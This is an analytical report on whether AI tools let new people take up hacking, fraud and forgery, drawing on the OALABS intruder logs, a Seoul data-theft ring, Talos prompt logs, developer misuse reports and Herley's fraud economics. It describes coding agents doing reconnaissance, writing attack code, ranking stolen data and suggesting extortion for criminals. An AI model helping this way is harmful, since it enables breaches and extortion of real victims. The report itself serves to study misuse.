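Most of the AI-assisted intruders whose backgrounds are public already had relevant skills, and agents let them attack more organisations than before. But at least one man with little skill broke into more than a dozen companies, so agents can succeed against real targets as well as in RAND's retest. There is little sign that the less skilled intruders made money, and national figures are too coarse to show whether the number of intruders has grown.

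### A low-skilled attacker and 14 companies

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an unusually complete record of an AI-assisted intruder. He had broken into someone else's server and run two agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner found his files and gave the researchers a copy. The report describes more than 1,000 agent sessions and the breach of at least 14 companies.

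The sessions include what the man typed, so they are better evidence of the model's contribution than a police summary. He often gave instructions as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude then looked for exposed systems, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution he appeared to lack. The models he used were at least a generation behind the best available.

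His short instructions suggest a lack of skill but don't prove it, since an expert may also leave the details to an agent. He also seems inexperienced because he was careless with his identity, even asking Claude to edit his CV, and because he asked the agents how to make money from what he had stolen. Their suggestions included extortion and selling access to other criminals, which an experienced data thief would hardly have needed to ask about.

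Still, he may have been offending for some time. His files contained several other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests that he habitually took over other people's agents. The record doesn't show when he began, or whether he would have broken into companies without an agent. The total of more than 1,000 sessions for 14 known breaches, or about 70 per breach, suggests he was persistent, although some sessions concerned other matters.

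Claude estimated the value of the stolen data and ranked the companies in a report titled "Goldmine". The logs don't confirm that he collected any of that money. He could have sold data in a private chat that the agents didn't log, but more likely he got stuck. The agents had taken him through the technical steps of the crime, but he still needed to find a buyer or frighten a victim into paying.

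### Sixty companies in 44 days

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul said they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, private academies and businesses (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The break-ins began in September 2025. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the 32-year-old alleged ringleader adopted an AI coding agent and an automated attack-testing system at the end of August 2026, and broke into 60 companies between 31 August and 13 October.

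That leaves about 30 victims for the preceding 12 months, or 2.5 a month. Sixty in 44 days is about 41 a month, so his rate rose roughly sixteenfold.

The size of the increase depends on the exact number of victims, which police gave only as about 90. It would be twentyfold with 85 victims and fourteenfold with 95. Police used seized data and the ringleader's own statements to work out what the group had stolen, so they may have missed some older break-ins. But even if he had broken into twice as many organisations in the first year as police believe, his rate would have risen eightfold.

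It is harder to say how much of the increase came from AI. 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, reports that the intruder began choosing targets indiscriminately at the same time, which would lead to more easy targets with any tool. He had also had a year's practice.

The general-purpose coding agent was one of his two new tools. The other, Artex, is an open-source program from China that carries out simulated intrusions by itself. Companies have legitimate reasons to test their own networks, so it isn't a purpose-built crime tool, but it is far more specialised than a chatbot. Its developers had already worked out how to organise an intrusion, whereas someone with only a general-purpose model would have to direct the intrusion themselves. Microsoft said in October that a hacking group linked to China had also used Artex, against hundreds of organisations around the world.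 Nobody knows how many companies the Seoul ringleader would have breached with the coding agent alone.

최 (2026), in *AI로 개인정보 90곳 해킹…820만건 빼내고 "돈 안 주면 유출" 협박까지*, reports that the man worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks, so he was not a novice. Headlines stressed instead that he had no background in information technology, and 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, announced that "anyone can hack" had become a reality. He had studied arts and sports, and told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with experience of mock attacks got further into a network with an agent than the agent did alone, and his experience may have helped him in the same way.

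Seoul police said that AI was lowering the barrier to cybercrime. But this man was already committing cybercrime almost a year before he adopted AI, so his case is evidence that AI helps existing offenders do more, not that it brings in new ones. It fits better with another police statement, that one hacker can now do in a short time what used to take a whole group.

AI sped up the hacking but not the extortion, which still took a group. The ringleader sent threatening emails, while accomplices called and texted the companies to demand money. They asked 38 companies for a total of 360 million won (about $272,000), and one company paid 300,000 won (about $230). Police say the sum was small because they acted quickly, but they suspect that other victims may have paid without reporting it. They had caught five accomplices between July and September, so the ringleader was losing the people who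 pressured victims just as he began to break into companies faster.

The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of the harm, because three insurance sellers and three funeral-service companies accounted for 57 percent of the stolen records. Most of the case is still an allegation, since the charges sent to prosecutors in October covered only 15 companies and about 900,000 records.

### A schoolboy and a hundred websites

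A case in Japan comes closer to showing a new person breaking in. Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling about 46,800 accounts at Bandai Channel, a video streaming service, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026). The company had to suspend the service. *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* (楊, 2026) reports that police said the boy had used ChatGPT to help write his program and had admitted the attack.

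He too had relevant skills, having taught himself about computers since the fourth year of primary school. 3DM's *日本15岁黑客落网！攻击万代频道退订4.6万用户* (2026), a gaming site's summary of the police account, adds that he found the weakness in the service himself and turned to ChatGPT afterwards. So ChatGPT helped with the programming after he had done what was probably the harder part.

The model added an offender only if the teenager would not have written the program without it. He had about five years of practice and might have managed alone, but the extra work might also have put him off. He had no grudge against the company, police found no misuse of the data he obtained, and he reportedly said he did it because he could. This resembles the drift that Goldsmith and Brewer describe, and saving a drifting teenager a few evenings' work could matter a good deal. But young people with some technical skill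 also caused large disruptions before ChatGPT existed, as in the Mirai attacks of 2016.

In a larger campaign, reported in October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites at a cost of about $50 per attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). If each breach took one attack, the campaign cost about $5,000 in AI fees. Almost anyone tempted to misuse AI could afford to try a few targets at that price, but the low cost is not evidence of how much this hacker knew. A "script kiddie" is a beginner, so whoever made the remark in the headline thought the campaign needed more than a beginner's skill.

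The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes another operation by one person against many targets. Its investigators found a mature, well-organised system for breaking into websites in bulk and stealing passwords and other secrets. The operator had added AI to this existing business to collect and sort the results more efficiently.

### What attackers' own prompts reveal about their skill

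Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026, lets readers compare several offenders. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected prompt logs and other files that attackers' AI tools left behind. Its researchers judged each attacker's skill from the questions the attacker asked, the mistakes they accepted and the parts of the work they directed themselves.

| Offender | Skill, as Talos judged it | What the offender achieved | Signs of income |
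|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for DDoS attacks | Little understanding of programming | A basic working tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs | None |
| French-speaking thief of passwords and access keys | Novice-to-intermediate programmer, intermediate intruder | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 | Tools for profiting from the data, but no payments described |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Novice-to-intermediate programmer, intermediate operator | As many as 582 hijacked machines mining at once | Payments to the offender's wallet |
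| Sender of bulk email | Novice-to-intermediate programmer, intermediate-to-advanced at running mail systems | A platform for tens of millions of addresses, with persistent faults | None |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester, perhaps working partly with permission | Junior-to-intermediate tester, weaker programmer | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, none of them correct | None |

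Four of the five already knew a trade but were weaker at programming. The bulk emailer understood how email providers limit suspicious senders but showed little interest in reading the code that Claude or another model wrote. The password thief could run a large intrusion operation but had not discovered the weakness it relied on. For such people, AI replaces a hired programmer. They are not new to the work, but AI may let them attempt something they could not have built themselves, so simply dividing people into novices and experts misses much of the change.

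The builder of the DDoS tool is the clearest beginner. The model produced working software, but the builder did not understand it and kept having to ask for repairs, which the model increasingly refused to make. The miner is the only person in the table with confirmed income, but the recovered conversations do not directly link AI to the mining software, so the miner may have earned that income without much help from a model.

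Talos concluded that an offender's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Beginners produced limited programs that they could not improve, while advanced users built sophisticated systems. This is compatible with the trial by Basque and colleagues, which found that novices gained most, because everyone in the trial did the same task, whereas offenders choose their own. Even if a model helps a beginner more than an expert with an easy attack, the gap between their results will widen if the expert uses the time saved to attempt a much harder one.

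Talos could study only people who had left their files exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the exposure as accidental, so careful criminals are probably under-represented. Everyone in the collection used AI, so it offers no comparison with intruders who did not. A judgement of someone's skill also doesn't reveal whether they had offended before.

### The cases that AI developers publish

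Developers of general-purpose models can see offenders who have not been arrested. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to scan thousands of companies' remote-access systems, break into networks and refine extortion demands. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic called the campaign highly sophisticated. Google found that FROZENLAKE, a Russian state hacking group, was using malware that got commands from a language model during live operations. Both state-linked groups were already capable before they used AI.

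By September 2026, Anthropic thought this had changed. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The state group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, partly because anyone could download software that organised agents in a similar way.

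The individual cases support a more limited conclusion. The report's most damaging criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they were in, so the agents supplied technical knowledge as well as speed. But the affiliates had stolen passwords, places to sell data and experience of extortion, which a beginner would lack.

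Another offender, a Russian speaker, had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. This person then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. As in the Seoul case, an experienced intruder used AI to repeat one method quickly against many targets.

Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. One of the group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. Students would once have needed years of experience, or a large team, to work at that pace. The group is good evidence that AI can reduce the experience people need for this work, but not that it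 can replace technical training.

The best candidate for a newcomer is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons). In spring 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks, took over at least four websites and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats. Claude helped to develop and debug the main attack, so the attack's quality doesn't show what the hacktivist could have done alone. Without knowing what this person had done before, we can't tell whether AI enabled a newcomer to break in or helped an experienced hacker do more.

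Anthropic says it published the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". A beginner's failed attempt would therefore be unlikely to appear, however common such attempts were. Developers also have a reason to publish cases in which they caught impressive opponents. They can observe only their own customers, so someone who ran an open-weight model at home would not appear in any developer's report.

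### What the aggregate figures can show

If AI were bringing in many new intruders, total intrusions should rise. In South Korea, organisations reported 1,236 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, 19.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to 서울신문's *생성형 AI 확산에 보안 ‘빨간불’…사이버 침해사고 19.5% 증가* (2026). DDoS attacks and ransomware infections increased sharply.

A rise of that size could have happened without any new offenders. If every victim had reported them, the Seoul ringleader's 60 break-ins in 44 days would equal about 5 percent of all the incidents reported in those six months. Four people working at his speed for 44 days could have carried out 240 break-ins, more than the whole increase of about 200.

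Changes in reporting could also explain a rise in reported breaches. Only 15 of the 90 or so organisations in the Seoul case had told the police, or about one in six. If that share is typical, an increase to one in five would raise the number of reports by 20 percent with no additional breaches. The number of intruders could also grow while the official count hardly changes, because beginners may prefer small businesses, which may be less likely to notice or report an intrusion.

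Arrest figures should be more informative because they concern people. 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026) reports that South Korea records about 3,500 hacking cases a year, and that police made an arrest in 22.8 percent of those from 2020 to 2025. The remaining cases have no suspect whose age, training or criminal record anyone could examine, and the offenders police catch may differ from the rest.

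Figures on software flaws are less direct evidence of how many offenders there are. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled since 2025, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent. If the share is right, attackers were exploiting about twice as many flaws as before.

That still doesn't measure the number of attackers, because one person can exploit dozens of flaws and thousands of people can exploit the same one. Much of the growth in recorded flaws probably reflects researchers and companies searching harder, now that AI has made flaws easier to find. The exploited share includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers have had less time to use the most recent discoveries. The exploited share also leaves out intrusions that need no software flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions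 that Anthropic described began with stolen passwords or other credentials.

### Why publicised cases cannot give a rate of entry

Counting known cases would not reliably show what share of intruders are newcomers, because the result would depend mainly on who becomes known. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 experienced intruders and 100 newcomers are active. If newcomers are careless, and 10 percent of them end up in the news compared with 1 percent of the experienced group, the news would feature 10 newcomers and 9 experienced intruders, so newcomers would seem to be the majority. If researchers instead publish mainly impressive operations, and 5 percent of the experienced group and 1 percent of the newcomers become known, the same population would produce 45 known experienced intruders and one known newcomer.

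Both kinds of selection affect the cases described here, and nobody has published a random sample. OALABS and Talos relied on offenders who had failed to protect their files, so their cases over-represent careless offenders. Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Police in Seoul publicised theirs as South Korea's first arrest for large-scale hacking with generative AI, and journalists then emphasised the most surprising detail, the ringleader's degree.

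Calculating a rate of entry also requires knowing when each person first offended and whether they would have offended without the model. The Seoul case is unusual in providing even the first, since the known break-ins began long before the ringleader started using AI. The man with 14 victims, the hacktivist and most of the people in Talos's collection could have first offended before or after they started using a model.

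A rise in AI-assisted cases will not show whether new people are breaking into organisations, because experienced intruders are adopting AI too, much as some counterfeiters may have adopted inkjet printers. Nearly every intrusion may soon involve a model at some point, even if nobody new takes up the crime.

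## How do cheap conversation and translation change who profits from fraud?

Fraud requires less technical skill than breaking into a company's network, but much more conversation. General-purpose models lower the cost of conversation in almost any language, so fraudsters can profitably pursue people who were once too sceptical or too poor to be worth the effort. Both beginners and established gangs benefit, but beginners probably keep less of the money because they compete with one another and still need somebody to move the proceeds.

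### Why a bad pitch can be good business

Many advance-fee frauds begin with an email about a fortune stuck in West Africa. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites a website that catalogues such emails, where 51 percent named Nigeria and a further 34 percent named another country in the region. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, and Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that such an absurd story saves the sender money by putting off people who would reply but never pay. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up time, and most of them realise what is happening before they pay.

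The fraudster's profit is then

profit = victims won × gain from each − unprofitable replies × cost of handling each

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster emails one million people. Only 100 of them would ever pay, and each victim brings in $2,000.

| | Crude pitch | Plausible pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Victims won | 30 | 90 |
| Unprofitable replies | 100 | 20,000 |
| Profit at $20 a reply | $58,000 | −$220,000 |
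| Profit at $0.50 a reply | $59,950 | $170,000 |

The plausible pitch makes money if each reply costs less than $9 to answer, and makes more than the crude pitch if the cost is below about $6. A fraudster working alone could hardly have used it, because answering 20,000 unprofitable replies at an hour each would take ten years of full-time work. A chatbot that answers the replies removes that limit.

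Herley inferred his explanation from the costs and did not test two emails against each other. Some fraudsters may copy emails that others send, but his explanation applies even if they haven't done the arithmetic, since he expected them to find the best strategy mainly by trial and error. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) makes the more general point that criminals who prey on the public have to profit on average, so they need either costs that stay low as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to find the right targets. The Nigerian story helps fraudsters find the right targets, while a chatbot keeps their costs low as they contact more people.

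### Who becomes worth deceiving

In the example, the plausible pitch has 60 more victims than the crude one. Many of them would presumably have dismissed a story about a Nigerian fortune, or looked it up, but they believe a sensible message that seems to come from their bank.

Cheaper conversation also makes smaller sums worth stealing. The plausible pitch draws 222 unprofitable replies for every victim. If each reply costs $20 to handle, the fraudster spends $4,444 on them per victim, so only people with substantial savings are worth pursuing. At $0.50 each, the total falls to $111, and someone with a few hundred dollars becomes a reasonable target.

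Even when conversations are cheap, fraudsters will still want to discourage most people from replying. Herley showed that talking to everyone is profitable only if the share of susceptible people is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an unprofitable conversation and G is the gain from a successful one. With a gain of $2,000, the share must exceed about 1 in 100 if a conversation costs $20, or 1 in 4,000 if it costs $0.50. If only 1 person in 10,000 is susceptible, a fraudster who held a 50-cent conversation with each of a million people would defraud all 100 susceptible people but lose about $300,000 overall.

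Translation matters most in small language communities. If a language has 100,000 reachable speakers, ten of them susceptible, and people respond in the same proportions as before, a fraudster would earn $5,800 from the crude pitch at $20 a reply. That would not cover the $10,000 cost of an employee who writes the language well, so the fraudster leaves these people alone. With a model that translates and answers for $0.50 a reply, the fraudster would earn $17,000 from the plausible pitch.

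Differences between people protect them in another way. In one of Herley's examples, a fraudster profits most by pursuing 34 percent of susceptible people if one scam works on all of them. If they fall into 20 groups that each need a different scam, and the fraudster can't easily tell who belongs to which, the most profitable share falls to 2 percent. Herley was writing about kinds of attack, but his reasoning probably applies in part to languages. A message about an American tax refund makes no sense to a Dane even in perfect Danish. A model can help adapt the scam to Denmark, but somebody still has to check that the message resembles what the Danish authorities send.

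Volunteers called scam-baiters reply to fraudsters to waste their time, and Herley proposed doing this more widely as a defence. Cheap conversation makes the defence much less effective. If each reply costs the fraudster $20 to handle, 2,900 fake replies would wipe out the crude pitch's profit, but at $0.50 it would take 340,000 to wipe out the profit from the plausible pitch. Defenders can also have chatbots write the fake replies, so the outcome may depend on which side pays less per message.

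Low costs also help beginners survive a run of failures. Herley considered a fraudster with $10,000 who gets one victim per thousand attempts. At $20 an attempt, the money runs out after 500 attempts, with about a 60 percent chance that nobody has paid by then. At $0.50, the same money covers 20,000 attempts, which yield 20 victims on average.

But beginners are also more likely to misjudge the opportunity, and their errors compound. In another of Herley's examples, a fraudster believes that susceptible people are ten times as common as they are, and overestimates the gain relative to the cost by a factor of five. He also thinks he can tell a good target from a bad one 99 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. His return is almost 7,000 times smaller than he expected. Fraudsters learn these quantities mainly from their own past attempts, so a gang with years of records has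 an advantage that a chatbot subscription doesn't provide.

### Why easier fraud can pay less

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to a fishing ground that is open to every boat. Money that one phisher steals is not there for the next, and each theft makes victims and banks more careful. As long as phishing pays better than people's other options, newcomers keep arriving. They stop when average takings have fallen to what the same effort would earn elsewhere:

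H(E) / E = a

Here E is the total effort of all phishers, H(E) is the total they can steal year after year at that level of effort, and a is the cost of a unit of effort, which is mostly the legal income they give up. Beyond a certain point, extra effort reduces the total as well as the average, just as too many boats reduce the catch.

Suppose 4,000 fraudsters each run one campaign a year and take $20,000, the same as they could earn legally. Each additional campaign lowers the takings of every campaign by $10. The table shows where the numbers settle after each of three changes.

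| | Campaigns | Fraudsters | Income per fraudster | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 | $80 million |
| A model halves the work | 5,000 | 2,500 | $20,000 | $50 million |
| A model lets in people who could earn only $10,000 legally | 5,000 | 5,000 | $10,000 | $50 million |
| A model halves the work and adds $30,000 to what each campaign could take | 8,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 | $80 million |

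When the model only saves labour, fewer people run more campaigns. When it instead lowers the skill needed, poorer newcomers replace the original fraudsters, who can earn more in legal jobs. Total profit falls in both cases because the supply of victims has not grown. When the model also makes new victims reachable, for instance in other languages, total profit recovers. The average fraudster is no better off than before in any of the three cases.

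Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* quotes Herley as saying that the more automation there is, "the lower the barrier to entry, [and] the lower the effective return". He and Florêncio thought that phishers earned far less than people supposed. The research company Gartner put American phishing losses for 2007 at $3.2 billion. Herley and Florêncio estimated $61 million a year, though they said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They started from measurements suggesting that 0.37 percent of web users typed a password into a phishing page each year, then assumed that half of those people had their accounts compromised and lost $200 each. Their $61 million would come to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in one underground market.

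People may keep trying even when fraud pays badly. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio suggest that many phishers are gambling on a lucky break, or believe stories of easy money and assume that they are doing something wrong. They compare this to the Klondike gold rush of 1897. More than 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found any gold, but merchants in Seattle sold the prospectors over $25 million worth of goods. Similarly, a user on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied said that a few of the people who fail at money-making schemes go on to pose as gurus.

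The forum threads also contain signs of falling returns. Typical AI schemes, such as selling machine-written e-books, needed large volumes to earn even a few hundred dollars a week. Some members discussing the trade in simulated sexual conversation argued that chatbots had made contact with a real person more valuable, and one advised charging more for it. If they are right, flooding the market with chatbot conversation partly removes customers' reason to pay for it.

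The fishing model assumes that anyone can enter, so it doesn't apply to a gang that can keep rivals out. It also assumes that the supply of stealable money is limited, but that supply may have grown considerably since 2008, as more people bank and invest online. The prediction that average earnings fall as newcomers arrive is therefore more reliable than the prediction that total losses fall.

### What newcomers lose to other criminals

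A newcomer who buys stolen card numbers from a stranger may receive nothing, or numbers that don't work. Forum users call such sellers "rippers", and Herley and Florêncio treat the expected loss as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a working card number is worth $35 to a fraudster but sells for $3.50. If buyers want to double their money, that price implies that 80 percent of the numbers on sale are worthless. On 1,000 purchases, sellers of working numbers would receive $700 and rippers $2,800.

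Gangs whose members already trust one another avoid losing money to cheats. This leads to a two-tier economy, in which organised groups make most of the profit and newcomers trade in open markets full of cheats. The free phishing kits that robbed their users belonged to the lower tier.

A newcomer who uses a general-purpose model no longer pays the tax on things the model can produce, such as translations and website text, but still pays it on stolen data and cash-out. The size of the tax today is uncertain. Herley and Florêncio wrote about open chat channels in the 2000s, and none of the studies they relied on had observed a completed sale. LabHost later attracted many paying subscribers, so some sellers have evidently won customers' trust.

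### Money mules

A money mule receives stolen money in their own bank account and passes it on, often believing this is a real job. Florêncio and Herley (2010) explain why thieves need mules in *Phishing and Money Mules*. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised electronic transfers, so they avoid making irreversible payments with only a password as proof of identity. A thief with a stolen password can move money to another account, but the bank can take it back. The mule, by appearing in person or confirming the payment, can send money that the bank can't recover.

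In Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, a thief moves $9,000 through a mule who keeps a tenth.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule, or the bank if the mule can't repay.

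When the two researchers wrote, criminals had far more stolen passwords than mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, said most handled a single transfer. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule. The shortage of mules would explain why criminals sold access to bank accounts for 5 percent or less of the balance.

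Banks also recovered much of what thieves moved. In five thefts from American organisations that Krebs reported, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of $5 million. Those cases are not a random sample, but they show that thieves with a stolen password can still fail to get most of the money.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in the number of stolen passwords would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, AI-written phishing could double the number of stolen passwords without increasing fraud, unless the supply of money mules also grew. Models might help recruit mules, since recruitment depends on persuasion. But a bank also considers whether an account holder could repay the money, and a better-written job advert does not make the holder more able to repay.

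Florêncio and Herley claimed all this only for stolen American bank passwords. In romance and investment fraud, the victims make the payments themselves. A victim who sends cryptocurrency does the mule's job by making a transfer that no bank can reverse, although the fraudster must still turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Persuasion therefore replaces a step that password thieves find difficult, so cheap conversation should make the most difference in these frauds.

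### Lone fraudsters and large operations

Large scam operations had cheap conversation before AI. In South-East Asia, criminal groups hold trafficked workers in guarded compounds and force them to write to victims. If a reply costs such a group $3, the plausible pitch in the first example already earns it $120,000, and a model that cuts the cost to $0.50 adds $50,000. The same model adds $112,000 for a lone fraudster who had been using the crude pitch at $20 a reply, so cheaper conversation by itself benefits the lone fraudster more.

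Cashing out favours large operations. A 2008 survey by the security company Symantec, reproduced by Herley and Florêncio, found that cash-out services advertised fees of 8 to 50 percent of the money. Suppose the victims' $180,000 has to pass through such a service. After the cost of replies, a lone fraudster who pays 50 percent keeps $80,000, while a group that pays 8 percent keeps $155,600. The lone fraudster is also more likely to deal with a ripper and lose everything.

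Cheap conversation probably brings in some new fraudsters, but many of them will depend on established criminals to get their money out. Large operations can replace workers with models, so fraud could involve fewer workers and more victims.

### Do people believe what the models write?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers to measure how persuasive AI-written messages are. An AI system researched some of the recipients and wrote to them without human help, and 54 percent of them clicked the link. Human experts' emails also got 54 percent of recipients to click, while generic phishing emails got 12 percent.

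Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. Most of the gap between 12 and 54 percent seems to come from personalising the emails, since the human experts achieved it too. The AI changes the cost of personalising them. Microsoft has cited a 450 percent increase in click-through rates, which may well come from this comparison, since 54 is 4.5 times 12. If so, the figure measures the advantage of a tailored email over a generic one, rather than the advantage of using AI.

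Heiding and Lermen also worked on a 2025 study of older adults, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* AI-written emails deceived 11 percent of 108 volunteers. The two experiments used different emails, so the lower figure doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool. The 2025 study shows that models can write emails that some older people believe, but not whether those emails are more convincing than a fraudster's.

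A victim who clicks on a link still has to be persuaded to pay, and in romance fraud that takes weeks of conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and estimated that 87 percent of the work consisted of structured conversation that a model could take over. They also ran a week-long trial in which volunteers chatted with human operators and with an AI, without knowing which was which. When the AI made a harmless request, 46 percent of volunteers complied, compared with 18 percent for the human operators. Agreeing to such a request is much easier than handing over one's savings, but the trial suggests that a model can already build trust, which is the slow and expensive part of these frauds.

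The forum evidence is less favourable to the models. Hughes and colleagues quote one user who said in spring 2025 that complicated questions exposed automated personas. Newer models would probably handle such questions better.

### Cloned voices

Fraudsters were using voice cloning before ChatGPT was released. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account after a phone call from someone who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer said the caller had used voice-cloning software. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes.

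Both groups had bank accounts ready to receive the money, and both knew enough about the company to make the request believable. A beginner with a cloned voice would still need such accounts and knowledge. Cloning a voice has also generally required specialised software, so cases like these are weak evidence about general-purpose models.

Forum users often talked about voice cloning, but Hughes and colleagues found that most discussion of faked voices and video in commercial fraud was speculation or repeated news reports. The most detailed account came from someone who sold content featuring an invented person. This user started with simpler fakes, spent the earnings on a computer and software, and by early 2025 was answering customers in a cloned voice. In this case, AI helped an existing business grow, and the growth took money and time.

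### What the loss figures can show

Americans reported $3.5 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before the end of that period, so general-purpose chatbots can't explain the threefold rise. Reported losses reached $16.6 billion in 2024. They grew by an average of about 43 percent a year before ChatGPT and 27 percent a year in the two years after it, although the average yearly increase in dollars was larger in the later period.

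The number of complaints rose by 7 percent between 2022 and 2024, from about 801,000 to 860,000, while the average loss per complaint rose by half, to about $19,300. Investment fraud accounted for roughly half of the increase in total losses. If models had mainly brought in amateurs who stole small amounts, complaints should have grown faster than total losses. The figures fit better with established operations taking more from each victim, with or without AI. But many people don't report small losses, so an increase in petty fraud could be partly hidden.

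A few answers can dominate surveys meant to find the unreported cases. Herley and Florêncio describe an American survey that estimated losses from identity theft at $15.6 billion. The researchers had excluded one person's doubtful claim to have lost $485,000, which would have raised the estimate to $27.9 billion. Another survey's estimate of $367 million in phishing losses was based on about three victims.

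Asking victims whether AI was involved doesn't solve the problem either. Most people can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, and some who report a cloned voice may have heard a skilled human mimic over a poor phone connection. A breakdown of losses by size and by the victim's language would be more informative. If cheap conversation and translation are changing fraud as the pitch model predicts, the number of victims should grow fastest among people with modest savings and in countries whose languages few fraudsters speak.

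## Who forges documents and images when no skill is needed?

General-purpose image models became good at rendering text in 2025. Any new forgers this created are most likely ordinary people who fake a receipt or a payslip, although the figures mainly show existing forgers changing tools. The best evidence that a convenient tool can attract many users comes from sexualised images of real people. After Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began editing photographs on request, its image output rose fourteenfold in nine days.

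Professional forgers make identity documents and sell them to repeat fraudsters, who often use them to open bank or cryptocurrency accounts under false names. Employees, tenants and insurance customers may alter a single receipt, payslip or photograph of a damaged car and have no other connection to crime.

### A forger who automated his own job

Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, used to edit passport scans by hand, and a good one could take him a week. He then built OnlyFake, a website that filled in a template with details the customer typed, and later added generative AI (Cox, 2026, *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*). Customers paid about $15 for a picture of an identity document and needed no skill at forgery. OnlyFake was a purpose-built crime tool, and much of the labour it saved was probably saved by the ordinary template software, not by AI.

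OnlyFake produced at least 10,000 documents between about 2021 and 2024, including American driving licences and passports from some 56 other countries, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. At $15 each, that would represent sales of 80,000 documents, so the true number may be several times the official minimum, unless the cryptocurrency customers paid with had gained value.

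Neither figure shows how many people bought documents. OnlyFake sold packages of up to 1,000, so ten customers could account for all 10,000. A package that size is useful to a repeat fraudster, who may open another account with each document, but not to somebody who wants to fake an identity once. An account in a false name can also replace a money mule, so the fraudster doesn't have to recruit one. Cox reports that North Koreans who posed as foreign IT workers also used the site.

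General-purpose models probably make little difference to these customers. They could already buy a forgery for less than a month's chatbot subscription, from a seller who knew each country's passport layout and would not refuse. The models may do more for people who want to set up a site like OnlyFake, which had already inspired imitators. The penalty may not deter them much, since a judge decided in June 2026 that the year Nazarenko had spent in jail was enough, as Law360 reported in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

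### Receipts since March 2025

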